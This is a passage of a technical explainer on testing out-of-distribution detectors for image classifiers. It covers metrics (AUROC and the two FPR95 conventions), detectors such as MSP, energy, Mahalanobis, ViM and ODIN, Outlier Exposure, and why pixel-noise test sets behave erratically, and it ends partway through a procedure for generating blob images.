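# Synthetic and natural out-of-distribution test sets for image classifiers

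## How an out-of-distribution test works

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class on a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting pictures that show none of those classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gives one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a brick wall or a square of random static, because it has no other outputs. The brick wall and the static are OOD, while a new photograph of a frog from the same kind of source as the training pictures is in-distribution (ID).

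A wrong label would do less harm if a low probability came with it, and often none does. For each input the network computes one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities are positive and add up to one for every input, even static. Because the exponential grows quickly, a modest lead in the logits produces a probability close to one. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives the top class 99.3%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%.

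One way to handle out-of-distribution images is to give the classifier an extra class, "none of the above". Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that this worked less well than an ordinary classifier with a separate detection score, even when the extra class was trained on outliers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, raise the more basic problem that a retrained network would have to cover an endless variety of images. Most work therefore keeps the original classes and adds a detector, which scores each image and uses a threshold to decide whether to flag it. What happens to a flagged image depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention calling in a person, moving to a safe state, or giving no prediction.

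### Ten scores worked by hand

To test a detector, researchers run the same classifier on ID images that it did not see in training and on a separate set of OOD images. They compute the detector's score for every image and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. Under the definition used by Bitterwolf and colleagues, no ID class may appear in the OOD images, even in the background, but many published sets break this rule.

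The baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it because probabilities tended to be higher on ID inputs than on OOD inputs, even though the OOD probabilities were themselves high, as with the 91%. A probability can therefore be good for ranking inputs even if it is useless as a measure of confidence.

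Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives five ID and five OOD images and gives them the following (invented) scores.

| Image | Group | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | ID | 0.99 |
| Ship | ID | 0.98 |
| Horse | ID | 0.96 |
| Frog | ID | 0.95 |
| Spotted fabric | OOD | 0.94 |
| House number | OOD | 0.73 |
| Brick wall | OOD | 0.66 |
| Kitchen | OOD | 0.58 |
| Cat, half behind a curtain | ID | 0.52 |
| Random static | OOD | 0.41 |

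The most common summary of such a list is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from sliding the threshold from one end of the scores to the other and plotting the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged. The area under it has a simpler reading, as the chance that a random OOD image looks more anomalous than a random ID image:

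$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(\mathrm{MSP}(x_{\text{out}}) < \mathrm{MSP}(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

with ties counting half. Five images of each group make 25 pairs. The truck, ship, horse and frog all score above every OOD image, which gives 20 pairs in the right order. The half-hidden cat beats only the static, which gives one more. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%.

A detector that scores images at random gets an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. A value under 50% means the detector tends to rank the OOD images as more normal than the in-distribution ones, which does happen. The AUROC doesn't depend on which group one calls "positive", as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, or on how many images each group contains. The digit classifier's AUROC on noise was 90%, despite the inflated probabilities.

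### Two meanings of FPR95

The AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. A second metric, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), therefore measures performance at a single threshold. It is the detector's error rate on one group when the threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly. Papers differ on which group they hold at 95%, and this choice can change the result considerably.

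Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives. They set the threshold $\tau$ so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, and count the ID images that it falsely flags:

$$P(\mathrm{MSP}(x_{\text{out}}) \le \tau) = 0.95, \qquad \mathrm{FPR95} = P(\mathrm{MSP}(x_{\text{in}}) \le \tau)$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues do the reverse. Their threshold keeps 95% of the ID images, and they count the OOD images that slip through:

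$$P(\mathrm{MSP}(x_{\text{in}}) \ge \tau) = 0.95, \qquad \mathrm{FPR95} = P(\mathrm{MSP}(x_{\text{out}}) \ge \tau)$$

With only five images in a group, getting 95% right means getting all five, because four would be 80%. To catch every OOD image in the table, the detector must flag everything at or below 0.94, the score of the spotted fabric. One ID image, the cat, falls below that threshold, so the FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%. To keep every ID image, the detector must accept everything from 0.52, the cat's score, upwards. That lets in the fabric, the house number, the wall and the kitchen, so the FPR95 is 4/5, or 80%. The FPR95 is higher under the second convention because the cat's low score sets the threshold, whereas under the first it causes only one false alarm.

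The same gap appears in published results. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) follows the second convention, as Liang and colleagues did. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has a test error of 5.16%, the same as the 2018 classifier's, and on photographs of house numbers the MSP reaches almost the same AUROC in both papers, 91.9% and 91.8%. It is very probably the same network, or one trained in the same way. Yet the FPR95 is 48.5% in the 2020 paper and 28.8% in the 2018 paper. Readers who compared the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that the baseline had become much worse in two years.

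Each convention has advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be of high practical value, and their measure shows how many false alarms that involves, which is useful when missing an anomaly is the worse mistake. But their threshold depends on the OOD set, so it can't be set in advance without a sample of the outliers to come. A threshold that keeps 95% of ID images can be set from ID images alone and used for every OOD set, which is closer to how a deployed detector would have to work. This threshold can be surprisingly low. On ImageNet-1K, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it was an MSP of 38% for two quite different networks, so with either network, an image whose most likely class had a probability of only 40% still passed as ID.

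Under either convention, a detector that scores at random gets an FPR95 of 95%, and lower is better. The two numbers are not interchangeable, and converting one into the other requires the full list of scores.

### What other detectors compute

The MSP uses only the network's final softmax probabilities, which are computed from the logits. A linear layer computes the logits, $z = W^\top h + b$, from the features $h(x)$, a vector of several hundred or a few thousand activations from the network's last hidden layer. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides detection methods into those that score the outputs or features of a trained network, those that change its training, and those that train with outliers.

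The energy score of Liu and colleagues stays with the logits. It is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

In the paper, the energy itself has a minus sign, so low energy means ID. A three-class network with logits (2, 1, 0) has an MSP of 0.67, and so does one with logits (12, 11, 10), because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are 2.4 and 12.4. Familiar images tend to produce large logits, and the MSP discards their overall size. If $S$ is the energy score, then $\log \mathrm{MSP} = \max_c z_c - S$. Both terms tend to be larger for ID images, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and a house number that had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

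How much this helps depends on the metric. Over the whole set of house numbers, the energy score cut the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR95) from 48.5% to 35.6%, but it also lowered the AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. The ranking improved near the threshold used for FPR95 and got slightly worse elsewhere, so readers need both metrics to see the full effect.

Feature-based detectors go back one step further, to $h(x)$. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means. Its score for a new image is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured against that scatter:

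$$S(x) = -\min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. If the features are uncorrelated, a step of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the training images have a standard deviation of 3, and 9 where their standard deviation is 1. An image can therefore count as distant because of an unusual value in a direction where the training images hardly vary, even if its logits look ordinary.

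Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines information from an image's features and its logits. After shifting the origin of the feature space, it finds the directions along which the training features vary most and removes the components along those directions from a new image's features. The remaining vector, called the residual, should be short for ID images. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant, chosen so that the the result matches the largest logit on average over the training data, and appends this value to the real logits as an extra logit. The extra logit acts as a "none of the above" class, but ViM does not need to train on outliers to produce it. The anomaly score is the extra logit's probability after a softmax over all the logits.

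Outlier Exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks and colleagues take a trained classifier and continue its training on two streams at once, labelled ID images and a large auxiliary collection of outliers, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly, at 10% per class for CIFAR-10. After training, the MSP serves as the score, as before. The method works only if low confidence on the auxiliary outliers carries over to kinds of outlier that the network did not see in training, so the auxiliary collection must not overlap with the test sets. It must also be varied. With noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the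 pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

### Where the mixed set of tests came from

Testing on a mixture goes back to the paper that introduced the baseline, in which Hendrycks and Gimpel used "realistic images and noise" as OOD examples. They tested their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on photographs of scenes from the SUN database and on Gaussian noise (CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes). They tested the digit classifier on handwritten characters from other alphabets, typeface letters, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and both Gaussian and uniform noise. They reported results for each set separately and for all of them pooled.

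Liang and colleagues used the same approach with more natural images. They made two sets each from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and LSUN, a collection of scenes, one by cropping patches of 32 by 32 pixels and one by shrinking whole pictures to that size. With iSUN, a subset of SUN, and the two kinds of noise, they had seven OOD sets, most of them with 10,000 images.

They used these sets to test ODIN, a detector that modifies the MSP. It first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to affect ID images more, and then divides the logits by a temperature, as high as 1,000, before the softmax. On patches from Tiny ImageNet, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, ODIN reduced the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, they chose the temperature and the size of the shift that worked best on 1,000 images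 held out from each OOD set, and such images would not be available for a detector in use. The ODIN paper reports that the choice of tuning images seems not to matter much, but Hendrycks and colleagues refused to tune on any test set and declined to treat the ODIN results as comparable with their own.

### The Outlier Exposure experiment of 2018

The Outlier Exposure paper reports using roughly twice as many OOD sets as most papers. Its main experiment compares the plain MSP with the MSP after Outlier Exposure for five image classifiers. It tests each classifier on eight OOD sets, except the one trained on house numbers (SVHN), which it tests on nine.

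| Classifier trained on | Network | Auxiliary outliers | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40-2 Wide ResNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | Gaussian, Rademacher, Blobs, Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN, CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40-2 Wide ResNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | The same, with CIFAR-10 in place of CIFAR-100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40-2 Wide ResNet | ImageNet-22K | The same, with other ImageNet classes in place of CIFAR-100 |
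| SVHN | 16-4 Wide ResNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | Gaussian, Bernoulli, Blobs, Icons-50, Textures, Places365, LSUN, CIFAR-10, Chars74K |
| Places365 | ResNet-18 | ImageNet-22K | Gaussian, Rademacher, Blobs, Icons-50, Textures, SVHN, ImageNet, Places69 |

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" uses a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a convolutional network 40 layers deep and twice the standard width. The network was trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), and a copy was then fine-tuned with Outlier Exposure for ten more. Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. The CIFAR images had been removed beforehand from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K, so that the auxiliary outliers and the test sets did not share pictures.

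Every test used one OOD image for every five ID images. This ratio doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95, but it does affect a third metric in the paper, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where random guessing would score about 17% instead of 50%. All results are averages of ten runs, and the paper rounds 99.95% up to 100%, so a printed 100 may not be a perfect score. The paper's FPR95 measures how often ID images are falsely flagged as OOD.

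The validation outliers used for tuning were separate from the test sets. They were either uniform noise or ID images that had been blended in pairs, cut into 16 tiles and shuffled, speckled, or altered in their colour channels. Uniform noise resembles the Gaussian and Rademacher images in the final test, so those noise sets were a little less novel than the photographs. The advantage can't have been large, since the validation sets were used only to choose one weight, $\lambda = 0.5$, for all the image experiments.

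The scores from this experiment are dated because they come from small convolutional networks of 2018, tested mostly on images 32 or 64 pixels wide. By 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues were testing vision transformers and much larger convolutional networks, many of them pretrained on about 21,000 classes. Even in 2018, scores depended on the network as well as the detection method. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Wide ResNet used for Tiny ImageNet with another convolutional design and kept plain MSP as the detection method, the average AUROC dropped from 64.9% to 55.4%.

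## Gaussian, uniform and Rademacher noise

Pixel noise is the easiest OOD test set to make. A program draws every colour value of every pixel independently at random. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and a set of 10,000 images takes seconds to produce. The images will not contain a recognisable object, such as a frog or truck, by chance. However, sets called "pixel noise" can have quite different statistics, and a large set may hold little more information than a single image.

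### Sampling rules

Uniform noise draws each colour channel value evenly from [0, 1], where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. A Rademacher image has −1 or 1 at every position, with equal probability. Bernoulli noise replaces the −1 with 0, for classifiers whose inputs lie between 0 and 1.

Gaussian noise needs an extra decision, because a bell curve has no ends and a pixel does. Liang and colleagues drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and then clipped it to the pixel range:

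$$x_i = \min(1, \max(0, g_i)), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0.5, 1)$$

The ends of the range are only half a standard deviation from the mean, so the clipping changes most of the values:

$$P(g_i < 0) + P(g_i > 1) = 2\,\Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.62$$

About 31% of the values are exactly 0 and another 31% are exactly 1. The remaining 38% are spread almost evenly in between, so the distribution is no longer bell-shaped. DeVries and Taylor (2018) used the same procedure in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, and Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) reused the whole collection of test sets in *Generalized ODIN*.

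Other papers give less detail. Hendrycks and Gimpel say only that they use "random normal noise". Hendrycks and colleagues specify an isotropic Gaussian, meaning the same spread for every value, but don't give its mean or standard deviation or mention clipping. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, clipped to [−1, 1], would fit that description, and fewer than 5% of its values would be clipped. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, use mean 0.5 and variance 1 for grey images and don't mention clipping. Without clipping, 62% of their pixels would have values outside the range possible in a real image.

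| Noise | Values at an end of the range | Standard deviation as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5, clipped to [−1, 1] | 5% | 0.24 |
| Uniform | 0% | 0.29 |
| Gaussian, variance 1, clipped to [0, 1] | 62% | 0.43 |
| Rademacher or Bernoulli | 100% | 0.50 |

The Gaussian set of Liang and colleagues is closer in contrast to Rademacher noise than to uniform noise, and it has nearly twice the contrast of the other Gaussian set in the table.

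Normalisation can change the contrast again. Hendrycks and colleagues standardise the input for all their image classifiers except the one for house numbers, subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In CIFAR-10 that standard deviation is about a quarter of the range from dark to bright, so after standardisation black is near −2 and white near 2. They matched the uniform noise in their validation data to "the input space of the classifier", which suggests that they also fed the test noise to the network without standardising it. In that case the Rademacher values −1 and 1 correspond to dark grey and light grey. If they standardised the noise like a photograph, the values correspond to black and white, which doubles the contrast. It is unclear from the paper which they did.

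### What random pixels lack

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, because most of them belong to the same patch of sky, fur or road. In pixel noise the values are independent, so the mean of $n$ values with standard deviation $\sigma$ has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging black-and-white noise over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels therefore reduces its standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.06. From across a room, a noise image looks like a flat grey square, while a photograph still has a bright top and a dark bottom, or a dark shape in the middle.

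Noise also has no edges. An edge is a line along which many neighbouring pixels change in the same direction. Noise has large jumps everywhere, but they hardly ever line up for more than a few pixels, so they don't form outlines and the image shows no objects.

Noise images also resemble one another in every overall measure. The length of a Rademacher image, as a vector, is

$$\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2} = \sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$$

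for every image without exception, since each squared value is 1. Unclipped Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 has nearly the same length, 55.4 on average, and varies by only about 0.7 from image to image. Two Rademacher images still differ at about half of their 3,072 values. Pixel by pixel they have nothing in common, yet their brightness, contrast and length are practically equal. Photographs vary a great deal in brightness and contrast.

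### Noise scores from 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues found that some classifiers reject such images easily and others do not. The FPR95 in this table is the share of ID images that the detector falsely flags when it catches 95% of the noise images.

| Classifier | Noise | MSP: FPR95 | MSP: AUROC | With Outlier Exposure: FPR95 | With Outlier Exposure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Gaussian | 5.4 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 100 |
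| SVHN | Bernoulli | 4.4 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.4 | 94.7 | 0.7 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rademacher | 47.6 | 79.9 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 54.3 | 64.7 | 12.1 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rademacher | 39.0 | 79.4 | 17.1 | 93.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian | 72.6 | 33.7 | 45.4 | 76.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rademacher | 51.7 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 65.1 |
| Places365 | Gaussian | 37.1 | 72.2 | 9.4 | 93.5 |
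| Places365 | Rademacher | 60.4 | 47.7 | 13.5 | 90.2 |

The house-number classifier separates noise from digits almost perfectly, but the Tiny ImageNet classifier ranks Gaussian noise as more normal than a real photograph about two times in three. Rademacher noise is harder to detect than Gaussian noise for the CIFAR-10 and Places365 classifiers, and the reverse is true for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

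Noise seems to be harder to detect when the classifier has more classes. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC on Gaussian noise dropped from 97% with CIFAR-10 to 88% with CIFAR-100. The mean MSP on the noise was 77% with both, although spreading probability over 100 classes instead of ten should lower the top probability on an image that fits none of them. On photographs of scenes it did fall, from 72% to 56%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a classifier with many classes has to accept a wider range of images, and so is more likely to accept random ones.

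Outlier Exposure, trained here only on photographs, improved every row of the table. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the two noise sets remained by far the hardest of the eight test sets, with FPR95 values of 45.4% and 49.0%, against 11.6% or less for the other six. Part of the remaining error came from using the MSP as the score. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced it with a score that uses the probabilities of all 200 classes, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1% with the same network. This score, $H$, is the average of $-\log p_c(x)$ over all classes, which Outlier Exposure also minimises on outliers during training.

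Suppose the network gives a noise image a probability of 40% for one class and about 0.3% for each of the other 199. The MSP is the same as for a photograph whose top class also gets 40%. But $H$ is 5.8 for the noise image, close to its minimum of 5.3, and more than 13 for the photograph if most classes get one in a million. The jump in AUROC suggests that the network gave many noise images probabilities roughly like those of the noise image in this example.

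### Why 10,000 noise images may count as one

Noise images resemble one another, which may explain much of this erratic pattern. This explanation rests on how convolutional networks work, and published tables provide only an indirect test of it.

A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch, typically 3 by 3 pixels in three channels. On pixel noise, this sum has the same mean and standard deviation at every position in every image. The next layers apply the same functions at every position, so each feature also has the same distribution across the image, apart from border effects. Near the end, the network averages each feature over all remaining positions (8 by 8 in a Wide ResNet for CIFAR), and the average of so many draws is close to the distribution's mean. The feature vector $h(x)$ is therefore nearly the same for every noise image, and so are the logits and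 the MSP. The averages differ between photographs because their content differs.

The averaging is imperfect. In the deeper layers, neighbouring positions depend on largely the same pixels, so 64 positions amount to far fewer independent draws. A network can also amplify small differences. The scores should therefore fall in a narrow band rather than at a single value. The argument does not apply to fully connected networks, such as the digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, because they do not average over positions.

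The extreme case still gives clear predictions. Suppose that every noise image receives exactly the same MSP, $s$, and let $F(s)$ be the share of ID images with a lower MSP. A random ID image then beats a random noise image with probability $1 - F(s)$, which is the AUROC. To catch 95% of the noise, the detector must put its threshold at $s$, which catches all of the noise and flags a share $F(s)$ of the ID images. Under this convention

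$$\mathrm{AUROC} + \mathrm{FPR95} = 100\%$$

Under the other convention, the threshold keeps 95% of the ID images. The noise scores then fall either all below the threshold or all above it, so the FPR95 is 0% or 100%. It switches between them where $F(s)$ is 5%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 95%.

| ID images that score below the noise | AUROC | FPR95, catching 95% of the noise | FPR95, keeping 95% of ID images |
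|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 6% | 94% | 6% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 66% | 34% | 66% | 100% |

A set of 10,000 noise images would then measure one number, $s$, very precisely. More images would not help predict $s$ for another network trained the same way from a different random start, because the whole set provides only one observation of $s$.

### Evidence for a narrow band of scores

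The clearest evidence that noise scores are narrowly spread comes from papers that set the threshold to keep 95% of the ID images. Liang and colleagues tested the MSP of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. On Gaussian noise the AUROC was 84.3%, but the detector accepted 99.2% of the noise. On uniform noise the AUROC was 84.1%, and the detector accepted 98.2%. Patches from Tiny ImageNet had a slightly lower AUROC, 82.0%, but the detector accepted only 66.6% of them. Random scores would lead it to accept about 95%. The noise scores are therefore usually lower than ID scores but almost never in the range of the lowest 5%, which would not happen if they were widely spread.

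Vernekar and colleagues report a similar pair for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. With the MSP as the score, Gaussian noise had an AUROC of 80.0% and an FPR95 of 99.1%. If all the noise images had identical scores, the FPR95 would be 100%. A threshold just above those scores would catch all the noise and flag 20% of the clothing, so the detection error, which is the lowest average of the two error rates at any threshold, would be 10%. The reported detection error was 17.5%, so the noise scores were narrowly spread but not identical. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the Mahalanobis detector's results for Gaussian noise were very close to what identical scores would give. Its AUROC was 50.9%, for which identical scores would give an FPR95 of 100% and a detection error of 24.6%. The published values are 99.9% and 24.6%.

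The 2018 results of Hendrycks and colleagues use the convention that catches 95% of the outliers. Here the sum of the two metrics measures how spread out the OOD scores are. If $s_{95}$ is the score that 95% of the OOD images do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{FPR95} + \mathrm{AUROC} - 100\% = F(s_{95}) - \text{mean of } F(s)$$

The right-hand side is zero if all OOD images have the same score, and 45 points if their scores are distributed like those of ID images. For the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, it is between 6 and 28 points in the eight noise rows and between 28 and 51 points for most sets of photographs.

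Some of this agreement is weak evidence, because on an easy set the FPR95 goes to 0% and the AUROC to 100%, so the excess shrinks however the scores are spread. This applies to every row for the house-number classifier, and probably to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Rows with a middling AUROC are more informative. With the Places365 classifier, Gaussian noise has an AUROC of 72.2% and an FPR95 of 37.1%, an excess of 9 points, while photographs of textures have an AUROC of 66.6% and an FPR95 of 84.1%, an excess of 51 points. Rademacher noise on CIFAR-10 is an exception. Its scores show no sign of unusual concentration, since its excess is 27.5 points, almost the same as for photographs of scenes from LSUN.

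### Large differences between training runs

Hsu and colleagues trained each network three times and published the standard deviations. For a DenseNet, another convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-100, the MSP had a mean AUROC of 48.0% (standard deviation 28 points) on Gaussian noise and 65.0% (22 points) on uniform noise. On the six sets of photographs the standard deviations were between 1 and 4 points, so the three networks scored photographs similarly but noise very differently.

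Differences between networks do not prove that the scores of any one network are close together. The paper's other metric, the share of OOD images caught when the detector keeps 95% of the ID images, gives stronger evidence. For a version of ODIN with no tuning on outliers, this share averaged 33.3% on Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 47. Three networks with shares of 0%, 0% and 100% would have that mean and a standard deviation of 47.1 (dividing by three), and no other three percentages with that mean spread as widely. On uniform noise the mean was 66.1% and the standard deviation 46, which fits two networks that caught nearly everything and one that caught nothing. Hsu and colleagues do not publish the individual runs, so this is an inference, but if it is right, none of the three networks had a share near the printed average of 33.3% on Gaussian noise.

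When the AUROC is near 95%, small differences in it have large effects on the share of noise caught. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the MSP on Gaussian noise was 94.0% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while the share of noise caught was 48.8% with a standard deviation of 26 points.

Results for a second architecture are less clear-cut. On Gaussian noise, three ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100 had similar AUROCs with the MSP, averaging 51.5% with a standard deviation of 1.8. Untuned ODIN detected an average of 46.6% of the noise, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation would be larger if each network had detected either all of the noise or none of it, so at least one network must have had noise scores on both sides of the threshold.

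Larger images provide another test of this argument, because they give a network more positions to average over. Hsu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on 224 by 224 pixel photographs from 173 classes of a dataset called DomainNet. As expected, the MSP detected Gaussian noise less well than photographs of classes the network had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 71.3% on the noise and 75.1% on the photographs, and it caught 0.6% of the noise and 15.3% of the photographs.

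Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new network for each of their ten runs. Their Places365 classifier was a single pretrained network, so its ten baseline runs probably differ only in the images sampled. The 24-point gap between Gaussian and Rademacher noise may therefore be specific to that network.

### Confidence far from the training data

Narrow scores explain why noise images stand or fall together, but not why the score is often so high. A theoretical result is frequently cited on this point. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are a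 linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

Multiplying all the values of an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves, where the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. The gap between the largest logit and the next one then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes, and ignoring the constant $a$, a gap of 0.5 gives the top class a probability of 62%. At ten times the distance, the gap is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. Unless two classes tie exactly, the top probability approaches 100%, even as the input becomes less and less like anything in the training data.

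The argument needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the range of inputs is bounded. Among 32-by-32 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the furthest from uniform mid-grey are the Bernoulli images, in which every value is 0 or 1, at a distance of 27.7. The clipped Gaussian noise of Liang and colleagues lies at about 24, uniform noise at 16, and a typical CIFAR-10 photograph at about 14. Pixel noise is thus at most about twice as far out as the training images, and a theorem about unlimited distance does not apply at that range.

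Noise differs from photographs mainly in its direction in the space of images. The theorem still identifies a weakness that matters here, since nothing in ordinary training lowers the logits away from the training data. For this reason, Hein and colleagues treat images as a separate case and propose a training method that searches for the most confident prediction in the neighbourhood of an outlier and lowers its confidence.

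Vernekar and colleagues built a test set of points outside the pixel range. The points are drawn at random from a sphere around the origin whose radius is the largest norm of any training image, so about half of their values are negative. For the clothing classifier, the MSP had an AUROC of 48.4% and ODIN had 0.25%, which means that ODIN scored nearly every one of these points as more normal than nearly every picture of clothing. For the digit classifier, the MSP had an AUROC of 99.3%. High confidence on inputs outside the range of real images therefore also depends on the network and dataset.

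### Other detectors on noise

In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, ODIN accepted at most 1% of the Gaussian or uniform noise images while keeping 95% of the ID images, for two kinds of network and both CIFAR datasets. These low rates may partly reflect tuning on noise, because if noise images score nearly alike, the 1,000 used for tuning provide almost complete information about the other 9,000. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the tuned detector accepted 0.2% of the Gaussian noise images, whereas the untuned version of Hsu and colleagues accepted 67% on average with the same network design.

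Other methods detect noise well without training on it. DeVries and Taylor add a second output to the network, a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's prediction and the correct answer, with weight $1 - c$ on the correct answer, and a penalty of $-\log c$ keeps the network from relying on the correct answer every time. A low $c$ on a new image suggests an outlier. Across three network architectures trained on house numbers, the MSP accepted 7% to 13% of Gaussian noise and 12% to 20% of uniform noise at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. The learned confidence accepted at most 0.5% of either, but it accepted 13% to 19% of patches cut from LSUN scenes.

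The Mahalanobis detector gives contradictory results depending on which layers it uses. Hsu and colleagues summed the distances from several layers and obtained an AUROC of at least 99.9% on both kinds of noise with the DenseNet. Vernekar and colleagues did not combine layers and obtained the 50.9% on digits mentioned above. This is probably because early layers respond to small-scale contrast, where noise differs from photographs almost everywhere, while later layers mainly keep what helps distinguish the classes.

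A small design choice can greatly affect how well Hsu and colleagues' own detector recognizes Gaussian noise. Their network computes each logit as a quotient, $z_i = h_i / g$, with a common divisor $g$ between 0 and 1, and the detection score is the largest $h_i$. With the DenseNet, if $h_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned class vector, the AUROC on Gaussian noise is 99.9% for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If $h_i$ is an ordinary inner product, the AUROC is 99.1% for CIFAR-10 but 6.8% for CIFAR-100. An inner product grows with the length of the feature vector and a cosine does not, so the detector may mistake noise for normal images because noise produces unusually long feature vectors. Feature length can't be the whole explanation, since a ResNet-34 with cosines and no divisor had an AUROC of only 23.5% on the same noise.

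High scores on noise are also a poor guide to performance on photographs. With the DomainNet classifier, the Mahalanobis detector separated Gaussian noise from ID images with an AUROC of 99.9%. On photographs of unfamiliar classes, its AUROC was 53.6%, barely above chance, while the plain MSP reached 75.1%.

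## Blobs, plain colours and other generated patterns

In pixel noise, each value is independent of its neighbours. Other generated images have some structure, such as bright shapes on black, a single flat colour, stripes or a blurred haze. Each resembles a photograph in only one or two respects, which makes it easier to see which features affect a detector's output. Some also look like the output of a broken camera, so a detector that accepts them could also accept images from a camera that breaks during use.

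### How to make a blob image

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their blobs only in words, as "algorithmically generated amorphous shapes with definite edges". Bitterwolf and colleagues, who credit Hendrycks and colleagues for the blobs, give a three-step procedure for generating them.

1. Set each colour value of each pixel to 1 with a probability of 70%, and otherwise to 0.
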